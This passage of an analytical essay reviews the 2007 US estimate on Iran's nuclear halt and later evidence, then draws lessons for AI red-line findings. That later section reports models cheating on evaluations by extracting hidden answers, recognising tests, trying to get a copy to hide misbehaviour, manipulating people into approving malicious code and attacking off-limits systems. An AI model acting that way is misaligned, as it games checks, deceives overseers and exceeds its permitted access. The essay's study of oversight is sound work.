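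According to the governments that supplied information for the 2011 report, the officials who ordered the halt were worried about the security situation in Iraq and neighboring countries. This supports Kissinger's and Bolton's explanation, that Iran stopped because of the American invasion of Iraq, more than the agencies' own. The exposure of Iran's nuclear work could still have mattered, since it made an American attack easier to justify. But of the claims the agencies made with high confidence, the one about Iran's motive now looks the weakest.

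### The stolen archive

On the night of 31 January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in southern Tehran and took about 55,000 pages of documents and a similar number of files on disks. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu displayed some of them that April and said they proved Iran had lied when it denied ever having a weapons program.

A team from Harvard's Belfer Center, including the nuclear experts Matthew Bunn and William Tobey, examined a selection of the archive's documents in Israel in January 2019 and published *The Iran Nuclear Archive* that spring. They concluded that senior Iranian officials had decided in the late 1990s to build nuclear weapons and test one underground, and that the engineers had made more progress than outsiders realized. The AMAD Plan called for five warheads. The team wrote that the government had stopped *most* of the program in late 2003, and that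 the documents did not settle what Iran had planned since.

Albright had access to more of the archive and drew a different conclusion, which he and Sarah Burkhard set out in *Iran's Perilous Pursuit of Nuclear Weapons* (2021). The documents record discussions in 2003 about splitting the work. Activities with a plausible civilian explanation would continue openly, at universities for example, and the rest would continue in secret. He argues that Iran shrank the program and dispersed it to hide it from inspectors, but never stopped wanting the weapon or working toward it.

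Inspectors took samples at places the Israelis had pointed to and found particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared. Iran calls the archive a forgery, but forged documents would not explain the uranium. Readers who share Porter's doubts about the earlier laptop files may still suspect the archive, since it comes from Iran's chief adversary. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that three of the sites had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear program that ran until the early 2000s. It had no credible indications that Iran was running another one.

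In 2015, before the archive was known, Heinonen argued that the agencies had misread the engineers' "final reports" as a sign that the work was over. "I think it's for further use," he said. The archive makes his view more plausible, because Iran kept tens of thousands of pages for fifteen years when burning them would have been safer. But this doesn't show that the work continued. A government that had stopped but wanted to be able to resume would also keep its files, and the agencies had said that Iran was keeping the option open.

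### Stopped or dispersed

Few dispute that an order went out in 2003, that the plan for five warheads ended, that Fakhrizadeh kept some of his people together in new organizations, and that some relevant research continued. Albright calls this a smaller program, while the American agencies call it a halt with some leftover research.

A good part of the argument over "halted" is about what the word means. Suppose a carmaker cancels a model, closes the production line, moves the engineers to a research department and keeps the drawings. Some people would say the company had halted the car and others that it was keeping the project alive, though both might agree on everything the engineers did each day.

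Some of the disagreement is about facts, though. Albright's description is better if someone was still assigning tasks to the dispersed teams so that the results would add up to a bomb, and the agencies' is better if the scientists were mainly keeping up their skills. The archive is weak evidence here because nearly all of it dates from before the change. The IAEA found coordination only up to the end of 2003, but Iran never gave it full answers. On the public evidence, the agencies' account seems somewhat more likely to me than Albright's, provided it describes a halt to most of the program, as the Harvard team put it.

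In 2007, the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council doubted that the halt covered the entire program. The IAEA's later findings support that doubt, although the two bodies based it on gaps in the intelligence, not on knowledge of the particular work that continued. Anyone who had quoted their reservation along with the estimate's opening sentence would have had little to correct after 2011.

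The choice of word also matters to a government planning for a restart. If Albright is right, that government would have to allow for less warning, because a team that has stayed together and kept its records can finish a weapon sooner than one that has to start again.

### How the other judgments fared

| Judgment in 2007 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by late 2009 was possible but very unlikely | Right. Iran did not enrich above 5 percent until February 2010 |
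| Iran would probably be able to make enough sometime in 2010–2015 | Probably right, though Iran never tested it by making weapons-grade uranium |
| The State Department's bureau: unlikely before 2013 | Doubtful. In June 2010 CIA director Leon Panetta thought Iran would need about a year |
| Not enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015 | Right. The Arak reactor never ran, and Iran removed its core under the 2015 agreement |
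| Iran had probably imported some weapons-usable fissile material (low confidence) | No public evidence has confirmed it |
| Iran could eventually build nuclear weapons if it decided to | Well supported. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent |

Panetta, whose figure the Arms Control Association quotes, assumed that Iran would expel the inspectors and use its existing stock of reactor-grade uranium. He allowed another year for a means of delivery. The agencies therefore did well on the enrichment timetable, the part of the estimate that got the least attention in 2007.

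### Repetition and confirmation

American officials have kept repeating the main finding, in changing words.

| Date | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | Ronald Burgess, Defense Intelligence Agency | No sign that Iran had decided "to move ahead with the program" |
| February 2010 | Dennis Blair, Director of National Intelligence | Iran was keeping the option open; unknown whether it would decide to build weapons |
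| July 2010 | State Department | The program "was ordered halted in fall 2003" |
| January 2012 | James Clapper, Blair's successor | Almost the same as Blair |
| February 2024 | Annual threat assessment | Iran was not doing the *key* work needed for a testable device |
| July 2024 | Report to Congress | That sentence was missing |
| November 2024 | Report to Congress | Iran was not building a nuclear weapon |
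| March 2025 | Tulsi Gabbard, Director of National Intelligence | Iran was not building a weapon, and its leader had not reauthorized the program suspended in 2003 |

The omission of July 2024 alarmed people who followed these texts closely. The agencies now wrote that Iran had undertaken activities that better positioned it to produce a nuclear device, but similar wording had appeared before. In a passage reprinted by Treverton, Clapper told Congress in January 2012 that Iran was developing capabilities that "better position it to produce such weapons". The important change was the removal of the earlier sentence. American and Israeli officials had reportedly been studying signs of new Iranian computer modeling that year, and the agencies may no longer have been comfortable with a flat denial, even though the word "key" had already left room for lesser work.

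In 2010, Thielmann predicted that the next update would acknowledge some continuing weapons research without withdrawing the finding of a halt or concluding that Iran had decided to build a bomb. He also noted that the government intended to keep even the update's main conclusion secret, so outsiders would have to infer it from the wording of officials' testimony.

Treverton wrote in 2013 that the main conclusion had "stood the test of time" and that new information tended to confirm it. But a finding doesn't become more likely when the same agencies repeat it, because they share files and nobody who signed off on the estimate gains by admitting a mistake. Outsiders have also been too ready to claim that officials retracted the finding. Joscelyn wrote that Hayden and McConnell had never believed the estimate, yet McConnell said in 2009 that he stood by its conclusions and Hayden was still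 defending it in 2015.

Repetition does add something if the agencies have been looking in the meantime and would have noticed a restart. How much it adds depends on how good they are at noticing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst begins with a 25 percent chance that Iran has secretly restarted, and the agencies then see nothing. If they would detect a restart 80 percent of the time, the chance falls to

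(0.25 × 0.2) / (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75) = 0.0625,

or about 6 percent. If they would detect it only 20 percent of the time, the chance is still about 21 percent:

(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75) ≈ 0.21.

The Council had doubts about this in 2007, and Burgess was open about the uncertainty in 2010, adding that "we don't know what we don't know".

The IAEA's work is better confirmation, but it is only partly independent because much of the agency's information about the halt came from governments, presumably including the United States. The archive is the closest to an outside check, because Israel had disputed the American finding within a day of its publication and had no incentive to produce Iranian papers that recorded a halt to most of the work. Israel chose which papers to show, but its selection would more likely have favored Albright's reading.

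### The finding and the strikes of 2025

In her testimony on 25 March 2025, Gabbard also told senators that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons, and that Iranians had begun to publicly discuss building them.

On 12 June the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, mainly because Iran had not explained the undeclared material and sites from the old program. The board did not find that Iran was building a bomb. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, arguing that Iran was close to a weapon.

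Reporters then asked President Trump about the testimony of his intelligence director, Tulsi Gabbard, which is summarized in PBS News' *America's spies say Iran wasn't building a nuclear weapon* (2025). "I don't care what she said," he answered (quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Amateur spies for hire*, 2026). He said that she was wrong and that Iran had been very close to having a bomb. He could have argued, without contradicting her, that the enriched uranium mattered more than the absence of an order to build a weapon, as Schlesinger and Bolton did in 2007. Gabbard then wrote that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to. This statement was about capability and did not contradict her testimony, but many people took it as a retreat.

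On 22 June 2025 the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and a nuclear center at Isfahan. Trump said the sites had been obliterated. Within days, journalists obtained an initial assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by months. Officials dismissed the assessment partly because the agency had marked it "low confidence".

The evidence was bound to be thin so soon after the strikes, but that was no reason to believe the opposite. According to JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026), which cites a Reuters report, the agencies thought before the strikes that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and afterward in nine to twelve. The difference of about six months is much closer to the leaked figure than to obliteration.

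But the time Iran would need to build a bomb after deciding to do so differs from the delay the bombing caused. Iran International's *أكسيوس": وقف الهجمات الأميركية على إيران بعد 13 ليلة متواصلة*, relaying the *New York Times*, reports that the damage would have delayed Iran by only about six months if it had immediately started repairs or enriched elsewhere. American officials said it did neither, so the program was stalled for longer.

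In November 2026, the agencies gave the same grade, low confidence, to an estimate that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 ballistic missiles, although the White House had said in April that the arsenal "has been razed". Despite its low grade, the estimate was consistent with others. World Israel News' *Iran has 2,500 ballistic missiles in arsenal, US intel believes* (2026) reports that Israeli officers thought Iran had more than 1,500 and that other Western estimates gave at least 1,700.

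### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump cited an "imminent threat" and said Iran had been weeks away from a bomb.

Less than three weeks later, Gabbard (2026) submitted written testimony that she presented as "the Intelligence Community's assessment" of threats to the country. CNA's *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* (2026) reports that she wrote that the 2025 strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment program and that Iran had made no effort since to rebuild it. She left this out when she spoke. When Senator Mark Warner asked whether she had done so because of what the president had said about an imminent threat, she replied that time was running long, according to Mint's *Tulsi Gabbard says Iran hasn’t rebuilt nuclear program* (2026). She also wrote that Iran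 had been trying to recover from the severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure. This is consistent with her statement that Iran was not rebuilding its enrichment program if Iran was clearing rubble and securing equipment but not installing centrifuges.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether the agencies had assessed that there was an imminent nuclear threat. Gabbard answered that it was up to the president to decide what counted as one (Zeale, 2026). Ossoff's question had a factual answer, because he had asked what the agencies had concluded, though Gabbard's reply has some merit, since "threat" combines facts with a view of how much risk to accept. The agencies were also publicly divided. Joseph Kent, the director of the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned the day before the hearing and said that Iran had posed no imminent threat, while CIA director John Ratcliffe told senators that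 it had posed an immediate one.

Khamenei's death also made the old finding less useful. Gabbard had tied the finding to his personal decision in March 2025, and the drafters had explicitly assumed in 2007 that Iran's leadership would stay much as it had been since 1989. They had also warned that even a decision to give up nuclear weapons would be "inherently reversible". Before the war, Gabbard had cautioned Trump that killing Khamenei could bring more radical people to power, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard warned Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz*, which relays the *Wall Street Journal*.

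By July the agencies believed that his son and successor, Mojtaba, wanted nuclear weapons. Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that he sees little value in a crude bomb and prefers a warhead small enough for a long-range missile. Officials cautioned that much of the intelligence on his views predated the war. He was wounded in the war and had not appeared in public since.

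The headline of NDTV's *Mojtaba "More Interested" In Developing Nuclear Weapons Than His Father* went further than the evidence. The article, which drew on the same *New York Times* report, stated that Iran had not restarted its nuclear program. Iran had moved some centrifuges to a deep underground complex known as Pickaxe Mountain, and American officials thought the main purpose was to protect them. The 2026 headline presented a judgment about intentions as activity, the reverse of what many readers did in 2007 when they took a judgment about activity to be about intentions.

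Reuters reported in November that the CIA had stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council the year before, and that none of the Council's recent work had focused on the Iran war, according to Radar Online's *Intelligence Rift Deepens Under Trump as CIA Stops Co-Authoring Reports* (2026). The CIA disputes this and says it participates fully. If Reuters is right, statements of what "the agencies" think about Iran now reflect less debate between agencies than the 2007 estimate did.

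Inspectors can do little to fill the gap. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*, relaying the Associated Press, describes a confidential IAEA report of 13 November 2026. Inspectors had not been to the bombed sites since June 2025. They had never visited another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and did not know exactly where it was or whether it held nuclear material. According to The Insider's *AP*, they also could not verify the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which they should check every month under the agency's rules. That uranium would be enough for about ten weapons if enriched further.

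That month the State Department began offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program. Iran complained to the IAEA about the reward and asked the agency to keep its work confidential, so the offer may have made it harder to get inspectors back in. On 12 November Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, urged the government to consider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

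Six days later Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, proposed "gradual, technical steps" to let inspectors return, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). American aircraft had struck a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island the day before. No public evidence showed that Iran had gone back to building a warhead, but with the inspectors shut out, anyone was much less likely to see such work.

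## Implications for findings that an AI red line was crossed

AI companies and the people who test their models now publish findings that resemble the one on Iran, such as that a model has or hasn't reached a dangerous level of skill, or that a company has stopped some line of work. Officials may have to act on these findings when they concern an AI red line, which is an agreed limit on what AI systems may do or be used for. Crossing a red line is meant to have consequences. The lessons drawn from Iran are inferences, since the companies and testers presumably didn't write with the 2007 estimate in mind.

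### Who can issue a finding

The most detailed findings come from the developers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, judges its models under its Preparedness Framework, which Fortune (2026) describes as an internal policy on safety precautions. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a similar Responsible Scaling Policy. Each company writes the limits, runs most of the tests, and decides whether a model has crossed a limit and whether the safeguards are good enough.

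Some outside testers also publish findings. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two, METR and Frontier Design, that examined the model before release. Such testers depend on the developer for access. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR reports an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat its evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

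Government institutes publish findings on how AI models behave. The UK AI Security Institute said that Anthropic's Mythos model had invented online identities to pressure people into approving malicious code, according to a news report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. These institutes have mostly relied on developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. In August 2026 OpenAI promised to work with "relevant government agencies and select AI safety organizations" on its next model, which let the company choose at least some of its evaluators.

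Under the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. From August 2026 it can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But the Commission would be finding that a company had breached the Act, which requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Act doesn't set a level of capability, in hacking for example, at which a model becomes illegal.

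### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach that level:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of all severity levels, in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
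- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

The Iran estimate used "cannot rule out" for possibilities considered unlikely but serious enough to mention. OpenAI seems to have meant something much closer to "quite possibly", since it wrote that Astra's early results were strong enough to leave the question open. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said "we now believe" Astra met it. The wording became firmer over 25 days, but OpenAI never gave a probability. In early August, one reader could have put the chance at 10 percent and another at 70 percent, and both could have cited the text in support.

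The August phrase had one advantage over the grades of 2007, because OpenAI had decided beforehand what would follow from it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. The company had to take these precautions unless it could exclude the danger. In 2007 no rule tied any grade to any action, so Bush and his opponents each used the finding to argue for their own policy.

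"Cannot rule out" needs a probability threshold before it can trigger action, because almost nothing can be ruled out completely. Below what probability would OpenAI have felt free to carry on?

The September finding is also hard to check. OpenAI did not state which of the two conditions Astra had met, although its plain-language explanation follows the first. It reported that Astra got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on that test, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-defended web browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

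That is strong evidence of unusual skill. But the first condition refers to "many" critical systems and to flaws of every severity, and OpenAI reported succeeding against only a few targets. It may have tested others, and a careful company should err on the side of declaring the threshold crossed. An outside auditor would still have to ask how many systems count as "many", much as lawyers have had to ask what "manufacture" means in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

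OpenAI's rules allow it to release a model that reaches the Critical level if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI judged that Astra's did. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as automatic filters, would have to catch the rest, about one request in twelve. OpenAI did not say what failure rate would have been too high, so the company that wanted to sell the model also decided what "sufficiently" meant.

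### Three measurements of one model

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

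| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when someone is barefoot and over 3,000 when they wear boots. The middle result, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, so it is barely a measurement. METR did not consider any of the three results a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

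Suppose an agreement had set a red line at 100 hours. The model would have been well below it under METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, and far above it if cheating counted as success. If the cheating attempts were discarded, nobody could have said which side of the line the model was on. The right method depends on the danger the line is meant to prevent. An employer who wants honest software should count cheating as failure, but a government worried about a model breaking into things to get what it wants might think the cheating was the most relevant part of the test.

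The estimate's definition of "nuclear weapons program" had the same kind of effect on its first sentence, but METR handled the problem better. It printed all three results in its summary and explained why they differed. METR judged that the model did not reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up or take over AI research). It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, rather than on any of the three results. The inference is reasonable, though it relies on data from the company that METR was checking.

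Two weeks later, OpenAI stated in the introduction to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached even the lower High threshold for self-improvement. Someone who read only that sentence would not know that an outside tester had tried to measure the strongest model and got results that differed by a factor of more than twenty.

### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

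Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, assesses the model against two weapons thresholds. The lower threshold, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, while CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapons. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

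"Treats as having" describes a decision about precautions, made without settling the facts. In its summary of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic (2026) conceded that it was difficult to say "with full confidence" whether any model passed the lower threshold. The company assumed its recent models did and added filters to block dangerous requests. This approach, like OpenAI's "cannot rule out", lets a company act before it has proof.

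Anthropic gave a firmer answer on CB-2. Experts found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on abstracts, and made scientific errors that a user without the right training would miss. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce human experts. It still gave Opus 5.5 broader biology safeguards than it gave the less capable Claude Sonnet 5.5, although it judged that neither had crossed CB-2. In practice, the company was treating some models as closer to the line than others.

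In June Anthropic had called its CB-2 judgment on an earlier model, Mythos 5, much less clear than for previous models, and the wording of the threshold had changed that year too. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old description focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new one requires a model that could functionally replace world-leading specialists in developing a new weapon from start to finish. Anthropic called this a clarification, but a model that greatly helped such a team without being able to replace the world's best specialists might cross the old threshold and not the new one. A company that can reword a limit while its models are approaching it has more control over the finding than Iran had over the wording of the estimate's footnote.

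Outsiders can check only part of this. MCNAIR reviewed the CB-2 finding on Mythos 5.1 from public evidence and pointed out how much it depended on tests that need a lot of human labor. Such tests are slow to repeat, and their results depend on which experts take part.

Anthropic has also mixed likelihood with confidence, as readers of the Iran estimate did. In August it raised its estimate of the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by acting in unintended ways from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The word "low" doesn't show whether Anthropic thought a catastrophe had become more likely or was less sure of its old estimate. Anthropic would have been clearer if it had given a probability for the harm and separately explained how the incidents had weakened the evidence.

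Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does set out its argument claim by claim. It calls one danger "very unlikely", namely that a model has severe, undetected tendencies to misbehave across most situations. It supports this with four narrower claims, two graded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Weaker pieces of evidence can legitimately add up to a stronger conclusion, but only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst starts at even odds and that each of the four pieces alone would lower the chance to 30 percent, or odds of 3 to 7. If they are fully independent, the odds become

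(3/7)⁴ ≈ 0.034,

which is a chance of about 3 percent. If all four depend on the same tests, the chance is still 30 percent.

### A fictional finding, written twice

Imagine an agreement that forbids very large training runs without inspectors' approval, and a developer called Brackley that has broken it. Inspectors who followed the model of 2007 might begin their report like this:

> We judge with high confidence that in March 2028 Brackley halted its prohibited training program; we also assess with moderate-to-high confidence that Brackley is at a minimum keeping open the option to train prohibited models.

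They would explain in a footnote that "prohibited training program" excludes the training that Brackley has reported as commercial. A minister reading the first clause would reasonably conclude that the trouble was over. She would not learn what the company had done, whether it had started again, or whether a similar run was continuing on the same chips.

The second version uses the percentages that American intelligence agencies adopted in 2015 and keeps likelihood and confidence in separate sentences.

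> Brackley very likely (80–95 percent) broke the agreement in February 2028 by exceeding 10²⁷ calculations in a training run without prior approval. Training that continues from a saved model counts as part of the same run. Our confidence is high because electricity meters and chip records, which we obtained separately, agree. One of our four teams puts the chance that the run passed the limit at 60 percent, because it does not count work that Brackley repeated after equipment failures. Brackley almost certainly (95–99 percent) stopped the run on 3 March, and our confidence is high because inspectors were in the building. However, it kept the partly trained model and could resume within hours. It likely (55–80 percent) had not resumed by 20 March, the date of our latest information, but our confidence is moderate because we have only electricity readings since 10 March. Brackley also likely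 (55–80 percent) had no other prohibited run, but our confidence is low because we have not visited two of its five data centers. Taking these together, there is a roughly even chance (45–55 percent) that Brackley was doing no prohibited training on 20 March. We did not examine training below the limit, the use of finished models, or Brackley's intentions. An approved run continues on the same chips and could help Brackley finish the one it stopped. If a breach is at least 55 percent likely, the agreement requires Brackley to seal the saved model and open all its data centers within 48 hours. At 80 percent or more, Brackley must also start no new large run for 90 days.

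If there is a 97 percent chance that Iran halted its weapons work, a 70 percent chance that no other weapons work continued and a 75 percent chance that the work did not restart, each assuming that the earlier claims are true, then the chance that all three are true is 0.97 × 0.70 × 0.75 ≈ 0.51. The 2007 estimate did not include an overall figure.

The dissent also affects what Brackley must do. If the dissenting team is right, Brackley has to open its doors but can keep training other models. In 2007 the Energy Department's doubt about a complete halt changed no one's obligations, which may help explain why so few people noticed it.

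This version is much longer, and most people would see only the first two sentences, so they state the breach first and then add that the halt could end within hours. A journalist could still write "Brackley stopped", but would have to skip the accusation to do so. The precise definition also has a drawback, because it shows Brackley how to stay within the limit. The company could train several models just below the limit and combine what they had learned, or train a small model on the answers of a large one. Whoever enforced the agreement would have to revise the definition periodically, preferably between cases.

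### Where the comparison with Iran fails

Inspectors of AI could have much better evidence than the stolen notes and intercepted conversations that American analysts reportedly had about Iran's warhead work. A very large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, usually for weeks, and the developer's own computers record it. The developer could save copies of the model at intervals, and in principle an inspector could rerun a short stretch of training from one saved copy to check whether it produces the next. METR was also able to read the raw reasoning that GPT-5.6 Sol writes out as it works.

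But records only help with the places inspectors know about, as with Brackley's unvisited data centers. Records are also better evidence of what a company did than of what its model can do. An inspector can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, but METR had direct access to GPT-5.6 Sol and still could not settle on a number for its capabilities.

A model may also behave differently during a test. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about being in an evaluation, and OpenAI reported incidents that included the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehavior.

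METR found the model's obvious misbehavior somewhat reassuring because it showed that OpenAI could detect such behavior and was willing to report it. METR added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide it. Earlier that summer, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. In a simulation OpenAI built from that incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack off-limits systems in 56 percent of tests, and the later model, Astra, did so in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, but by METR's reasoning the result could also mean that Astra was better at recognizing when it was being tested.

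METR's caution is justified, but it comes close to the mistake analysts made over Iraq, when they took both the presence and the absence of evidence as signs of guilt. The way to avoid that mistake is to decide in advance what result would count as reassuring. METR suggests deep access to a developer's internal systems, which could help show whether a model had learned to behave or just to avoid being caught.

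AI developers can also reverse a halt much faster than a government can restart a weapons program. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused "certain frontier training" for two weeks, then resumed smaller work under stricter controls. It held back a large run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. The Iran estimate came out 33 days after its cutoff for new information. With the same delay, a finding that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks could have come out more than two weeks after the pause ended. OpenAI's statement also covered only "certain" training, so anyone who shortened it to "OpenAI paused training" would have repeated the mistake that many readers made about Iran's halt.

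Iran kept its warhead files for fifteen years, but it would still have needed laboratories, explosives and trained people to build a warhead from them. An AI developer that stops a training run can save the half-finished model and resume training from it later. Sealing or deleting the saved copies is therefore more important in AI than any declaration that work has stopped, though inspectors would still have to consider whether other copies exist elsewhere.

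The dual-use problem is also worse for AI. Security defenders look for unknown flaws in browsers too, and OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced skills to selected security testers first. Few activities in AI are as incriminating as designing a warhead. Negotiators may have to set red lines at a measurable level, as they do when they limit how far a country may enrich uranium, and accept that some harmless work will cross them.

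The last difference is that AI developers assess themselves, whereas the United States was assessing a rival. Critics of the Iran estimate reasonably watched for exaggeration, but readers of a developer's findings should generally watch for understatement. OpenAI's Critical finding is fairly believable because it delayed the company and restricted its product, although a claim to have built something dangerously powerful can also be good advertising. Negative findings, such as Anthropic's on new weapons and OpenAI's on self-improvement, most need an outside check because they save the company money.

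### The case for a plain yes or no

Some people would prefer inspectors to say only whether a developer crossed the line. Brackley's lawyers could spend months disputing whether 78 percent should have been 82, and its government could cite "moderate confidence" as a reason to wait. Courts convict or acquit on uncertain evidence, and the IAEA's board found Iran in noncompliance in 2005 without attaching a percentage. Journalists covering the 2007 estimate left out most of its confidence levels anyway.

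This is a good argument about the decision, because somebody has to end the discussion and either impose the penalty or not. But a court decides by applying a standard of proof that everyone knew beforehand, and the IAEA's board had Iran's own admissions to rely on. If a red line has no agreed standard, each side can supply its own. One government will want proof beyond reasonable doubt while another will act on suspicion, as one would expect when a false alarm and a missed violation do different harm.

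A yes-or-no finding also doesn't show how close a developer is to the line. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 does not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but also that the model scored 55.8 percent on a test built from its engineers' own problems, where a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85. The scores let readers see how far the model is from that level and compare it with the next one. Perhaps partly for reasons like this, Anthropic's 2026 policy puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's evaluations. An earlier model had already reached the ceiling of many of Anthropic's concrete tests, according to the same summary, which left more to judgment. Overall assessments are more informative, but they make it easier for a company never to reach the point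 where it has to stop.

Grading the finding and deciding whether the red line was crossed can be left to different people. Inspectors would publish the graded finding, along with the evidence and any dissent. A separate body would then apply the agreed standard and announce whether the line was crossed and what the response will be. Brackley could then challenge the evidence, but not the meaning of the grade.

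It would not remove the temptation to shade the evidence. Inspectors who know that 80 percent triggers a 90-day ban may report 79 to avoid it, much as the Clinton administration concluded that it could not prove there were missiles in the containers. The pressure is greatest when one number separates no penalty from a severe one. A series of smaller steps would reduce it: sealed copies and access for inspectors at a fairly low probability, a pause at a higher one, and fines or a long ban only when the evidence is very strong. The early steps are easy to reverse if the inspectors are wrong, and they would also produce much of the missing evidence.
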